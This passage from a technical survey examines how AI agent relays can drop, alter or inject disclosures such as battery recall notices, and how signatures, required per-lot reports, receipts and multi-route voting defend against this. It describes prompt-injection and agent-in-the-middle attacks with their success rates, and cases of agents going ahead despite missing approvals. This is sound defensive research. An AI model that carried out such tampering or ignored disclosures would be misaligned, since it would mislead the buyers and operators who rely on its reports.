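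In the battery case, the attacker might plant a sentence in the inspection records claiming that the manufacturer has withdrawn the recall. The inspection agent accepts this and signs "No open recall on this lot." The relay forwards the statement unchanged, and the purchasing agent verifies the signature and orders dispatch. The signature may make matters worse, since an agent that might have questioned an unsigned claim has proof that this one came from the inspector. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) argues that payment mandates have the same weakness.

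Chen and colleagues conclude that trust has to begin at extraction. An inspection agent that writes its own disclosure doesn't have to extract it from someone else's request, which removes one source of error. But it still reads sensor logs, emails and old reports, which somebody may have tampered with.

### Checking a manifest before signing it

Chen and colleagues propose eight rules to apply before signing. The signer should require a genuine quotation for every item, keep the user's own text apart from forwarded text, and treat an item as mandatory only if its source contains a word such as "must" or "never". Every sentence with such a word should have a matching item, and each exception should stay attached to the requirement it modifies. A person should confirm any item that authorises an irreversible action. If a check fails, the signer should refuse to sign, and a signed manifest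 should include a record of its checks.

They turned six of these rules into code, leaving out the human confirmation and the record, and applied the code to the runs they had already collected. The checks blocked every unsafe commit caused by the injected lines. All 76 of these commits failed the test for missing items, usually because the attack had left a "must" sentence in the user's text without a valid item. Labels that separated the user's text from the injected line changed none of the outcomes.

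The checks also refused 34 of 120 requests that contained no attack, but only five of those 34 would otherwise have ended in a correct decision, four of them with Qwen3-8B. Another 16 would have ended in an unsafe commit because of an ordinary extraction error, and 13 had already failed or ended in a refusal.

The perfect score against the injections deserves less confidence, because Chen and colleagues took part of their checks' word list from the three attack templates they tested, and the attacker could not adapt to the checks. They point out that an attacker could keep the original quotation and change only a value in the rule. In the battery case, the manifest would quote the recall notice correctly beside a rule that requires *repair confirmed* to be 0.

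Another kind of check would probably catch that change. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a translator sees only the finished rule and restates it in plain language, and the restatement is then compared with the source. A translator that had not seen the recall notice would restate the altered rule as allowing shipment only while the repair is unconfirmed. This method finds rules that do not match their source, so it offers no protection when the attacker has corrupted the source itself.

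### Disclosures that no simple rule can express

Even a clear prohibition can turn into a bad rule. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a model extract rules from the written policies of a simulated airline and a simulated shop. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the shop rules because those rules could not work as written. One policy required agents to authenticate the user before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that also blocked the two tools for looking the user up, so no conversation could get past it. A much larger model avoided most such defects but not all. A careless rule for the battery lot could cause the same kind of deadlock if it forbade every action on the lot, including the message asking the manufacturer to confirm the repair, until the manufacturer had confirmed it.

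Nobody can fully verify that a rule means the same as the sentence it is based on. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), the text and the rule would have to permit and forbid the same actions in every situation the system can reach. No program can check this directly, because natural language is ambiguous. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) reports that ambiguous or context-dependent wording can produce incomplete or incorrect rules, and recommends human oversight where the stakes are high.

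Code can check very little in some instructions. *interwhen* (2026) mentions "respond as soon as possible" and "prioritize customer satisfaction". A disclosure that the purchasing agent should treat a reading with caution could be similarly hard to check. Other disclosures, such as "I could not open the manufacturer's recall page" and "My operator earns a commission on this sale", matter to the buyer but forbid nothing, so no particular decision violates them. They also contain no word such as "must", so the test for missing items in Chen and colleagues' checks would not detect their omission from a manifest, or even the omission of "This batch is under recall".

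Code may also check only the easy part of a requirement. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) describes a checker for voice assistants in cars that could confirm the assistant had asked the driver a question and received a "yes", but not whether the situation required a question. When the system could not validate a rule's details, it reduced the rule to advice. That is reasonable in a benchmark, where a faulty rule could force an invalid action. Reducing a recall notice's rule to advice would weaken the disclosure just as a bad relay does, so the operator should at least receive an alert.

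The inspection agent can still sign a disclosure that has no rule. The purchasing agent can then verify that the words are authentic, but what it does with them depends on its model's judgement. A signature would not have made "use discretion" any clearer to the models that Wang and colleagues tested.

### Who holds the key

Agent systems rarely use end-to-end signatures, partly because of the keys they require. Lun and colleagues accept that signatures would stop a gateway from rewriting messages, but note that someone must create, store and regularly replace private keys inside agent software. They designed their own defence to work without keys.

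The language model should never see the signing key, so in Chen and colleagues' design, code outside the model signs the manifest and the private key never appears in a prompt. Their reported runs, however, used one secret key, which the test software held for both signing and checking. Because a shared key cannot show which agent signed, they later gave each orchestrator its own key pair and replayed 832 stored manifests, which changed none of the verdicts.

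Keeping an agent's private key secret does not prevent its misuse. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (2025) describes a prototype in which each agent has a wallet for its private key, while the language model directs the security steps according to its instructions. An attacker who can steer such a model may be able to make it sign a false statement or skip the check on a message it receives. Fixed code should decide when a check is necessary, and the model should not be able to proceed without it.

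If the relay's owner also hosts the inspection agent, that owner can probably use the inspection agent's key, so a signature would no longer show which of the two a disclosure came from. Luo and colleagues raise a similar problem on the receiving side. If the relay's operator also distributes the software that checks signatures, users need an independent way to verify that software and the public key inside it.

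Both *MemLineage* and Chen and colleagues exclude stolen keys from the attacks they defend against. Someone who steals the inspection agent's key can sign a clean report for any lot. Purchasing agents will accept these reports until the inspection company discovers the theft, withdraws the key and notifies every agent that relies on it.

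## Dropped disclosures and how a receiver can notice them

A relay can get around a signature check by dropping the signed notice, because the purchasing agent's software then has nothing to check. The receiver can notice that a message is missing only if it has a reason to expect one.

Evidence attached to messages does not give a receiver reason to suspect that a disclosure was dropped. Ghosh's protocol backs claims with log records but is not meant to prove absence, because the sender chooses which records to disclose.

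### Forms of omission

| Form | What the relay does | What the purchasing agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| Drop everything | Forwards nothing from the inspection agent | No inspection news about any lot |
| Drop selected items | Forwards clean reports and removes recall notices | A normal flow of good news |
| Cut off the end | Forwards a log without its last entry, the recall | A log in which every signature is valid |
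| Delay | Forwards the notice after the lorry has left | An authentic notice that it can no longer use |

A purchasing agent that usually receives reports on several lots a day will soon notice if a relay drops them all, but it is much less likely to notice one missing recall among dozens of clean reports.

A relay can remove entries from the end of even a well-protected log without invalidating the rest. In the signed record that Laws and colleagues propose, each message contains the hash of the one before it, so removing a message from the middle breaks a link. But suppose the inspection agent keeps its log this way and records four passed tests, then the recall. If the relay forwards only the four tests, every signature and link is still valid, because the forwarded log is identical to the original before the agent added the recall.

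### The Byzantine generals

For decades, computer scientists have studied intermediaries that lie or stay silent. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) imagine a commander who sends an order to several lieutenants. The commander and any of the lieutenants may be traitors. They look for a procedure that ensures that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order, and that they obey the commander's order if the commander is loyal.

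Let the inspection agent be the commander, with the purchasing agent and a warehouse agent as lieutenants. The inspection agent orders each of them to hold or ship the batteries, and they tell each other what they heard. One of the three parties may be lying. If the messages are unsigned, the purchasing agent could face either of these situations:

| | The warehouse agent lies | The inspection agent lies |
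|---|---|---|
| Inspection agent to purchasing agent | "Hold" | "Hold" |
| Inspection agent to warehouse agent | "Hold" | "Ship" |
| Warehouse agent to purchasing agent | "My order is to ship" | "My order is to ship" |

When the warehouse agent lies, the purchasing agent must hold the batteries, because the inspection agent is honest and gave that order. The purchasing agent receives the same two messages when the inspection agent lies, so it must hold then too. In that case, the warehouse agent has a direct order to ship and hears that the purchasing agent was ordered to hold. It would receive the same messages if the inspection agent were honest and the purchasing agent were lying, so it must ship. When the inspection agent lies, then, one honest agent holds the batteries and the other ships them, which breaks the condition that they obey the same order.

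No procedure using unsigned messages can avoid this when one of three parties is a traitor. In general, more than two-thirds of the parties must be loyal, so coping with one traitor requires at least four parties. The result is correct, but Lamport and colleagues warn readers to distrust informal arguments like this one and refer them to *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) for a rigorous proof.

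Signatures make the three-party case solvable. The inspection agent signs its order, and each recipient forwards the signed order instead of describing it. A lying warehouse agent cannot show the purchasing agent a signed "ship" order, because the inspection agent never signed one. If the inspection agent lies by signing two conflicting orders, the two honest agents exchange them and both see the conflict. The signatures show that the inspection agent is at fault, and both agents apply a rule fixed in advance, such as holding the batteries whenever orders conflict.

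A lying warehouse agent could also send nothing. The purchasing agent would then have one signed order and no way to tell whether a conflicting one was still on its way. Lamport and colleagues assume, in their solutions for both signed and unsigned messages, that a receiver can detect the absence of a message.

The receiver also has to know when it has every message. Lamport and colleagues suggest requiring each party to send either the order or a statement that it will not send one, so that complete silence reveals a fault. This still relies on the receiver detecting the silence, and in a real system it can do that only by setting a time limit. A time limit requires a known maximum delay and clocks that roughly agree. If a message takes at most μ to write and deliver, and the clocks differ by at most τ, the receiver must wait for a message with *k* signatures until

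*T*₀ + *k*(μ + τ)

where *T*₀ is the starting time. Suppose the inspection agent starts at 9:00, each hop takes at most ten minutes, the clocks differ by at most one minute, and the relay adds its own signature. The purchasing agent can treat the notice as missing at 9:22.

Lamport and colleagues report that no procedure can solve the Byzantine generals problem without synchronised clocks or an equivalent, such as a minimum as well as a maximum message delay. This holds even if the worst the traitors can do is fail to send messages.

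A procedure also needs a default for when no order arrives. Lamport and colleagues use "retreat", and for batteries the natural default is "hold".

The purchasing agent in the original battery case has a harder problem than either lieutenant, because it receives the inspection agent's messages only through the relay. Lamport and colleagues note that if traitors relay every message from the commander to a lieutenant, nothing can guarantee that the order arrives. Signatures limit what the relay can substitute for the notice, but they cannot force the relay to deliver it. The purchasing agent can still learn to recognise that something is missing, or find a way around the relay.

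### Selective dropping in sensor networks

Engineers met this problem in wireless sensor networks, where small devices pass readings from one to the next until they reach a base station. In *Secure Routing in Wireless Sensor Networks*, Karlof and Wagner describe an attack called selective forwarding. A compromised device that drops every packet risks being noticed, because its neighbours may conclude that it has failed and choose another route. An attacker who wants to suppress readings from only a few devices can forward everything else reliably and attract little suspicion.

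Some of these networks also have aggregation points, which collect readings from the surrounding devices and send one combined message, much as a summarising relay does. Karlof and Wagner warn that an aggregation point may not be trustworthy, because an attacker could install one or take over an existing device. They also conclude that cryptography is not enough against compromised insiders, and that designers can at most hope for protection that declines no faster than the share of compromised devices grows. A chain with a single relay cannot meet even that standard, since one compromised agent controls everything that gets through.

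*Detecting Selective Forwarding Attacks in Wireless Sensor Networks* (Yu and Xiao, 2006) describes a way to detect the missing packets. Devices at intervals along the route send acknowledgements back towards the source. If a device forwards a packet and receives too few acknowledgements in time, it sends the source an alarm naming the next device on the route. Each source also numbers its packets, and a device that detects a gap in the numbers alerts the base station. In simulations with 400 devices and a route of about 20 hops, the scheme detected attacks with over 95% accuracy even when the radio channel had an error rate of 15%.

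That is a good result under harsh conditions, but it is hard to apply to recall notices. The source sent 500 reports, one every two seconds, and the plotted attacks dropped 10% to 30% of packets, while a purchasing agent may receive only a few recall notices a month and an attacker may need to drop only one of them.

Accidental losses can also mislead a detector. Ren et al. (2016), in *Adaptive and Channel-Aware Detection of Selective Forwarding Attacks in Wireless Sensor Networks*, give the example of a moving obstacle that suddenly blocks the signal between two devices. Language-model relays also lose disclosures by accident, and a new model or a tighter word limit could change their loss rate just as suddenly.

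Compromised devices can also send false reports about what they received. In an example from Yu and Xiao, devices 5 and 6 on a route are compromised. Device 5 drops the packet, and device 6 raises a false alarm against device 7. The source discards the genuine alarms from further upstream and marks devices 6 and 7 as suspect. Device 7 is not compromised, and device 5, which dropped the packet, goes undetected.

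### Sequence numbers and signed counts

The inspection agent could number its messages to the buyer and sign each number together with the text. If messages 41 and 43 arrive, the purchasing agent can detect that 42 is missing and ask for it. Each buyer needs a separate sequence, because otherwise messages to anyone else would leave gaps. The inspection agent therefore needs to identify the buyer, but in a chain of A2A tasks it may be able to identify only the relay.

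A gap in the message numbers shows up only when a later message arrives. If the relay drops message 43, which contains the recall, the purchasing agent doesn't learn of the loss until 44 comes, perhaps a week later. If the relay withholds everything after 42, no gap ever appears. The inspection agent can limit how long a loss goes unnoticed by sending a numbered message every hour, even when it has no news, provided the purchasing agent treats a missing one as a warning.

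Message numbers are harder to use when a relay summarises, because it may properly combine messages 41 to 43 into one paragraph. The relay could list the messages each summary covers, but a compromised relay can list message 43 and still omit its contents. The purchasing agent needs the signed originals to check the summary.

A signed count lets a receiver detect when entries are missing from the end of a log. The inspection agent closes the log with a signed statement that it has five entries, and the purchasing agent rejects any log that has fewer entries or no closing statement. But suppose the inspection agent closed the log after the four tests and reopened it two days later to add the recall. It has now signed two genuine totals, and the relay can deliver the four-entry version with the earlier total. The closing statement therefore needs a date, and the purchasing agent needs a rule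 for how recent it must be.

### Deadlines

In Laws and colleagues' scheme, the user signs a deadline along with the task, and every agent that receives the task checks that the deadline still matches the original. If an agent drops the task, the user finds out when the deadline passes, and an auditor can narrow the blame to two neighbouring agents.

This deadline applies to the result as a whole, so a relay that returns "The lot is in stock" on time has met it, even if it omits the recall. To protect the disclosure, the purchasing agent needs a separate deadline for the recall status.

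That deadline has to expire before the lorry leaves, and it is hard to choose well. With no attacker present, Laws and colleagues' tasks took an average of 45 seconds with gpt-6.1-sol and 197 seconds with Qwen3.8-27B. A one-minute limit would often raise false alarms about an honest relay running the slower model, while a ten-minute limit would give an attacker using the faster model plenty of time to interfere.

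The purchasing agent must also hold the batteries when the deadline passes without an answer. Many business processes instead go ahead if nobody objects by the deadline. Under that rule, the relay can get a recalled lot shipped just by waiting.

### Receipts and direct questions

Receipts let the source, rather than the receiver, notice the loss. The purchasing agent sends the inspection agent a signed statement containing the hash of the recall notice. If no receipt arrives, the inspection agent can resend the notice, try another route or telephone the buyer.

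The final receiver, here the purchasing agent, has to sign the receipt. In Yu and Xiao's scheme, devices along the route send the acknowledgements, and a compromised device can fabricate them. A relay cannot fabricate the purchasing agent's signature, but it can drop the receipt on the way back, so a missing receipt does not prove that the notice was lost. The inspection agent may then send a duplicate, which does little harm. The more serious problems are getting the right buyer's public key and reaching the buyer if the relay keeps dropping messages. Receipts give no protection if the inspection agent has neither the means nor the duty to follow up when one is missing.

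A receipt also proves only that the notice arrived, not that the receiver will act on it. In Sun and colleagues' work, executors read handoffs that mentioned a missing approval and went ahead anyway. A purchasing agent could likewise sign for a recall notice and then order the batteries.

The simplest way to avoid depending on the relay is to ask the source directly. Karlof and Wagner suggest that sensor networks may be most secure when the head of each cluster of devices communicates directly with the base station. In the battery case, the relay could still summarise the forty-page inspection report, and the purchasing agent could ask the inspection agent one question just before ordering: "Does this lot have an open recall?" The answer is short, so the purchasing agent would keep most of the convenience of using a relay.

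This fails if the purchasing agent gets the inspection agent's address from the relay, which could supply a false one, or if the inspection agent refuses to answer strangers. It also works only for disclosures the purchasing agent thinks to ask about. A buyer of batteries will think to ask about recalls, but perhaps not about whether the seller paid the inspector or whether the inspector skipped a test because a machine was broken.

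### What silence reveals about a lot

Suppose the inspection agent sends a message only when it finds a recall. If a fraction *p* of lots are under recall and the relay drops a fraction *d* of the notices, then

P(recall | silence) = *pd* / (*pd* + 1 − *p*)

With *p* at 10%, 1,000 lots give these results:

| Notices the relay drops | Lots with no notice | Of these, under recall | Chance of recall given silence |
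|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 0 | 0% |
| 20% | 920 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 50% | 950 | 50 | 5.3% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

Silence never raises the risk above 10%, the rate among all lots. If the relay drops every notice, the purchasing agent knows only what it would have known without any inspection. But if the agent assumes that the relay loses only 20% of notices, it will wrongly treat silence as evidence of a lower risk, and its estimate will be too low by a factor of almost five.

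That error can change the decision. At 2.2%, a buyer should hold a lot only if shipping a recalled lot would cost more than 45 times as much as delaying a sound one. At 10%, the threshold is 9 times.

A relay's average record offers little protection against an attacker who picks targets. Suppose the relay drops 1% of notices overall, all of them for orders on which its operator earns a large commission. The formula gives a 0.1% chance of recall for a lot with no notice. But if the relay drops every notice for those high-commission orders, a lot in one of them still has a 10% chance of recall, and the purchasing agent may not know which orders they are.

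### A signed report for every lot

The inspection agent could instead report on every lot, with a required field that contains either the recall notice or "no open recall". The purchasing agent would then expect a report each time and could notice when one is missing. Lamport and colleagues apply the same idea when they require either the order or a statement that no order will follow.

Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 lots are under recall and the relay deliberately drops 20 of those reports. Some of the other reports may also get lost by accident.

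| Accidental losses | Recalled lots with no report | Sound lots with no report | Chance of recall if the report is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| 5% | 24 | 45 | 35% |
| 10% | 28 | 90 | 24% |

Even with 10% accidental losses, a missing report is a far stronger warning than silence was before. But the purchasing agent doesn't need to estimate these probabilities. It can follow a fixed rule and ship nothing without a valid "no open recall" report for that lot. The relay then cannot get a recalled lot shipped by dropping reports.

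Holding lots with missing reports delays some sound ones. With 5% accidental losses, the purchasing agent would hold 45 sound lots in every 1,000 until it obtained the reports some other way. An attacker who wanted to disrupt the business could delay many more by dropping clean reports. Asking the inspection agent directly would be a sensible fallback, since the purchasing agent would need to do so only for lots with missing reports.

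The rule also depends on how the report is made:

- The inspection agent has to sign the field. Otherwise the relay can drop the recall and fill in "no open recall" itself.
- The report needs an expiry time as well as a lot number. Otherwise the relay could deliver a clean report signed on Monday for a lot recalled on Wednesday.
- The inspection agent has to check for recalls each time. A model that fills in "no open recall" out of habit produces a false report with a valid signature.

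Even a well-made report covers only the kinds of disclosure that its designer foresaw. If a form has a field for recalls but none for failed tests, the purchasing agent has no reason to suspect that the inspection agent's admission that it could not open the battery casing was dropped. An extra field for "anything else the buyer should know" would help, though an answer of "nothing" there would be much less reliable than a specific statement about recalls.

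### When silence is bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that buyers should assume the worst when a seller stays silent. Suppose sellers offer equal numbers of battery packs that hold 100%, 80%, 60% and 40% of their rated capacity, and buyers pay in proportion to the capacity they expect. Every seller has tested its pack and can either prove the result or say nothing.

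If all the sellers stayed silent, buyers would expect the average of 70%. Sellers of the 100% and 80% packs would do better by disclosing. The remaining packs would then average 50%, so sellers of the 60% packs would disclose too. Only sellers of the 40% packs would stay silent, and buyers would correctly take silence to mean the worst quality.

The argument requires proof to be cheap and buyers to reason this way. Buyers must also know that the seller has something to disclose. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that when they don't, some sellers can gain by withholding bad results. Suppose half the sellers of each kind of pack have never tested theirs. Untested packs average 70%, which raises the average among silent sellers' packs to about 63%. A seller who knows its pack holds 60% therefore gains by staying silent. Even if only one seller in ten has not tested, silent sellers' packs average 49%,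 and sellers of the 40% packs still gain by staying silent.

A purchasing agent that hears only about recalls is in much the same position as Dye's buyers. Most lots have no recall, so silence usually means that the inspection agent had nothing to disclose. With a relay between them, silence can also mean that the inspection agent sent a notice and the relay removed it.

This possibility also undermines the pressure to disclose. In Grossman's and Milgrom's argument, a suspicious buyer pays a silent seller less, so the seller discloses. Here the inspection agent has already sent a clean report, but a relay dropped it. If the buyer grows suspicious of the silence, the seller of a sound lot may lose the sale. A relay working for a competitor could drop the report on purpose.

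When every lot requires a report, the purchasing agent knows the inspection agent always has something to send, which restores the condition that Dye removed. The requirement can also remove the incentive to drop recall notices for a relay that earns a commission on each dispatched order. Once the purchasing agent refuses to order without a report, dropping a notice earns the relay nothing, and losing clean reports costs it commissions. To profit from a recalled lot, the relay's operator would have to get the inspection agent to sign a false clean report or find an earlier clean report that has not expired.

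## Sending a disclosure over several routes

If the inspection agent sends the recall notice through several gateways at once, an attacker who controls only one of them can no longer suppress or change it. MIRROR, the defence that Lun and colleagues designed to work without signing keys, uses this approach. The sender's software chooses several routes, which are separate delivery paths such as different gateways, message brokers or cloud regions. The purchasing agent accepts a message only if the same version arrives by more than half of the routes.

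### From one notice to a majority

With five routes, MIRROR would deliver the recall notice like this:

1. The inspection agent writes the notice once. Its software puts the text into canonical form, adds a sequence number and the time, and computes the hash.
2. The software chooses an odd number of routes, *k* = 2*t* + 1. Here *k* is 5 and *t* is 2.
3. It sends the full notice with its hash over *t* + 1 routes, here three, and only the hash over the other two.
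4. The purchasing agent's software waits for a fixed time and counts how many routes reported each hash.
5. If more than *k*/2 routes reported the same hash, the software takes the text from a full copy that matches it. Otherwise it rejects the message.

The hash alone doesn't authenticate the notice, since a gateway that changes the notice can also replace its hash. The change is detectable only because the other routes carry a different hash. The hash does stop a gateway from attaching other text to the winning hash. It also saves bandwidth on long messages, but the recall notice is only about 130 bytes and a hash is 32, so the inspection agent might as well send five full copies.

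The software requires matching hashes from at least three of the five routes, even if some routes deliver nothing. Suppose an attacker controls two routes and two of the other three are down. The purchasing agent receives two matching false hashes and one true one. If the software required only a majority of the hashes received, the agent would accept the false version. Because it requires three, the agent rejects the message.

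### The guarantee and its assumptions

Let *c* be the number of routes the attacker controls and *f* the number that fail by accident. Then

- if *c* < *k*/2, the purchasing agent will not accept an altered notice;
- if *c* + *f* < *k*/2, it will also receive the genuine one.

If the attacker controls fewer than half the routes, no false hash can reach a majority. If the attacker's routes and the failed ones together make up fewer than half, the remaining routes form a majority and all deliver the true hash. At most *t* routes are then compromised or failed, and *t* + 1 routes carry the full text, so at least one correct copy arrives.

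The guarantee assumes that honest routes deliver identical bytes, that nobody can find a second message with the same hash, and that the agents at both ends are honest. If the canonical form does not remove the harmless changes that honest gateways make, honest routes will deliver different bytes and the purchasing agent will reject genuine notices. Lun and colleagues consider conversion to the canonical form the most promising target for an attacker, but did not test attacks on it.

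Accidents and attacks both reduce the number of true hashes that arrive. Five routes can tolerate one hostile gateway and one outage, but two hostile gateways and one outage leave only two true hashes, and the purchasing agent rejects the notice. It should then hold the lot and ask the inspection agent directly. It at least has evidence that someone tried to send it something, which it would not have if a single relay had dropped the notice.

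Lun and colleagues' software also replaces any route that disagrees with the majority. An attacker can therefore also slow down an honest route until it times out and the software replaces it. Lun and colleagues suggest replacing a route only when it reports the same false hash as another one, since a timeout is poor evidence of tampering. They tested neither rule against an attacker who adapts to it.

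### Routes that share a provider

Five routes give little protection if one company runs them all, because whoever compromises the company controls every route. Lun and colleagues therefore sort routes into shared-failure groups, *G*₁ to *G*ₙ. Routes belong to the same group if one compromise would capture all of them. The guarantee holds against an attacker who captures a set *S* of groups only if

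Σ |*G*ⱼ| < *k*/2, summed over the groups *j* in *S*.

For the scheme to survive the loss of any one group of routes, the largest group must contain fewer than half of them. Five routes through a single provider fail this condition, but splitting them 2, 2 and 1 among three providers meets it, because losing one provider then removes at most two routes.

The table compares these arrangements. In the first row, an attacker captures each route independently with probability 10%. In the other rows, the attacker captures each provider independently with probability 10%.

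| Arrangement | Attacker controls a majority of routes | Attacker controls every route |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent routes | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| Five routes split 2, 2 and 1 among three providers | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Five routes through one provider | 10% | 10% |

The 0.9% is the probability of capturing three, four or five routes (0.81% + 0.045% + 0.001%). In the second row, capturing any two providers yields at least three routes. Three routes, one per provider, would give the same 2.8%, so the two extra routes add no protection against captured providers and help only when individual routes break down.

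The split also works only if no two providers have a hidden connection. If any two of the three rent their servers from the same company, that company controls at least three of the five routes. An operator can check the groups it knows about before sending anything, but Lun and colleagues have no method for finding unknown ones.

The last column matters if the inspection agent signs the notice. The purchasing agent can then recognise a genuine copy without counting votes, so one honest route carrying the full text is enough. Lun and colleagues agree that signatures are the better choice where agents already have a system for managing keys. Using several routes would still help, because a signature doesn't stop a single relay from dropping the notice.

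### Tests against an attacker on the routes

Lun and colleagues tested MIRROR with five routes on knowledge questions and two sets of programming tasks. They rebuilt the original agent-in-the-middle attack from its published description because its code was not available. On one set of programming tasks in AutoGen, they gave the attacker between one and five routes. The attack never succeeded with one or two routes and always succeeded with three or more.

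Lun and colleagues point out that this jump from 0% to 100% follows from the design. It confirms that the software counts votes correctly, but it doesn't show how hard capturing three real routes would be, because the five test routes were parallel requests to one shared backend and so formed a single shared-failure group. The 100% also partly reflects AutoGen's weakness on these tasks, where every altered message changed the result. In Camel, an attacker who won the vote would presumably succeed less often.

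The comparison systems had either no defence or a model judge, a language model that inspects each message and blocks suspicious ones. The ranges cover four ways of connecting the agents.

| Tasks and framework | Attack success, no defence | Harmless outputs the judge blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions, AutoGen | 20.1–83.7% | 0% |
| Knowledge questions, Camel | 1.4–89.8% | 10.2% |
| MBPP programming tasks, AutoGen | 100% | 0% |
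| MBPP programming tasks, Camel | 16.4–54.1% | 44.2% |
| HumanEval programming tasks, AutoGen | 100% | 0% |
| HumanEval programming tasks, Camel | 22.0–59.1% | 40.9% |

MIRROR reduced attack success to 0% in every case. On knowledge questions, the chain was the safest arrangement of agents in AutoGen but the most vulnerable in Camel, so an operator can't protect a system just by rearranging its agents.

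The judge reduced attack success to 0.4% or less in these tests, but in Camel it did so partly by blocking much harmless work. In a separate test with MetaGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge used 35 times as many tokens as the undefended system and still let some attacks through. MIRROR used no extra tokens, because no model reads the copies. It does use extra bandwidth and add delay, though Lun and colleagues did not measure the delay.

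### When the relay itself changed the notice

Sending copies over several routes protects a fixed message as it travels between two honest agents. If a compromised relay changes the recall notice to "Inspection complete. The lot is in stock" and sends that over five routes, all five hashes match. The purchasing agent then accepts the false report because the vote is unanimous.

To protect the original notice, the inspection agent must send the copies through the relays to the purchasing agent. It therefore needs the purchasing agent's address, and the relays must forward its text unchanged. Even an honest summary breaks this scheme, just as it breaks a signature, because five relays could summarize the same notice in five different ways and leave the vote without a majority.

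A buyer who wants summaries could instead ask several relays to report separately and compare the reports. This can expose a relay that rewrites the notice, even when that relay is the sender, a case in which MIRROR cannot expose it. But someone has to decide whether two differently worded reports agree, and the relays must not all share the same source of error.

### Choosing the report most like the others

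*Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) proposes a rule called SecMAS for this kind of comparison. A manager agent gives the same task to *m* agents, of which it assumes at most *f* are hostile. It converts each answer to an embedding and scores it by adding up its cosine similarities to the *m* − *f* − 2 answers closest to it. The manager keeps the highest-scoring answer. With ten agents and two assumed hostile, each answer's score depends on its six nearest neighbours, so two colluding agents cannot raise each other's scores enough to win if the honest answers are close together.

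In tests on 500 tasks in fields such as finance and healthcare, two of the ten agents in one group were hostile. Some attacks, in which the attacker refined false answers by trial and error, succeeded up to 100% of the time against other ways of combining answers. Success against SecMAS stayed near zero, even when the attacker knew the rule and could see the honest answers. However, the manager assumed exactly the right number of hostile agents, which gave it an advantage.

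The targeted attacks aimed for answers that differed substantially from the truth. A small edit to a recall notice is a harder case, because a report can closely resemble the honest ones and still change who may lift the hold. If two of ten agents are hostile and every honest answer has a similarity above 0.99 to the correct one, the theorem behind SecMAS guarantees only that the chosen answer's similarity is above about 0.90. Yan and colleagues' attack kept its edited messages at a similarity of 0.92 or more. The two papers used different embeddings, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but an answer that changed "manufacturer" to "seller" could plausibly satisfy the guarantee.

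If the relays discuss their reports, they may fail to agree. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), eight honest agents running Qwen3-14B tried to agree on a value with one to four hostile agents in the group. The hostile agents rarely got the group to accept a false value, but they often prevented it from agreeing. Groups without any hostile agents also frequently failed to agree. If the purchasing agent holds the lot until the relays agree, one hostile relay may be able to delay it indefinitely.

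*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports a more optimistic result, in which groups of seven agents stayed accurate on school mathematics problems with up to six hostile members. That would far exceed the one-third limit in the Byzantine generals problem. However, an honest agent can check a sum by redoing it, while a purchasing agent cannot reinspect a battery remotely. Wang, Chen and Gong also tested attacks on this paper's method of choosing the most confident answer and found it vulnerable with only two hostile agents in ten.

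### When the majority omits the recall

A majority vote works well for questions that most honest agents answer correctly. But honest relays often omit disclosures, so the typical report may leave out the recall. If three relays each independently omit it 60% of the time, at least two omit it 65% of the time, which makes a majority vote slightly worse than trusting one relay. SecMAS could likewise discard the only report that mentions the recall because it differs most from the others.

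For recalls, the purchasing agent can use a more cautious rule and hold the lot if any relay mentions one. A single hostile relay could then stop a sale with a false report, but the purchasing agent can ask the inspection agent before it gives up the order.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) reports an experiment involving a similar kind of omission. Three agents using different models reported hazard codes for chemical substances, and their votes decided the final list. Voting corrected 36 of the 37 failures by a single agent. In the remaining case, a server error removed one reply and one of the two remaining agents left out a code. MIRROR's rule of counting missing replies would have rejected that result, since neither list had two votes out of three. Keeping every code that either agent reported would have preserved the omitted code. The experiment covered only seven substances, and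 the failures clustered in a few of them, so it is weak evidence that different models fail independently.

### Relays that make the same mistake

Other experiments suggest that models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies, so a buyer who picks the best relay from each company may get less variety than expected.

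A standard formula converts this overlap into a number of independent votes. If *k* models have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine models from seven families that judged how pairs of sentences relate. The formula gives 2.18 votes, and adding more such models could never raise it above about 2.6. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Many of the sentence pairs were ones on which people also disagree, so a plain recall notice should cause less trouble.

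Copies of one model overlap even more. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 between samples from the same model. At those values, five relays running the same model would be worth between 1.0 and 1.6 independent relays. Agreement among them can be misleading. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed repeated answers from the older gpt-4.1 to hard science questions. In cases where at least 80% of the samples agreed, the most common answer was wrong 48% of the time.

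Suppose that each relay normally omits a recall notice 10% of the time. In 5% of cases, however, something such as a confusing phrase in the report affects all the relays, and each omits the notice 90% of the time. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models shared failure in this way. On average, a single relay omits the notice 14% of the time.

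| Relays | Majority omits the recall, if failures were independent at 14% | Majority omits it, with the shared cause | Every relay omits it, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| 3 | 5.3% | 7.5% | 3.7% |
| 9 | 0.4% | 5.1% | 1.9% |

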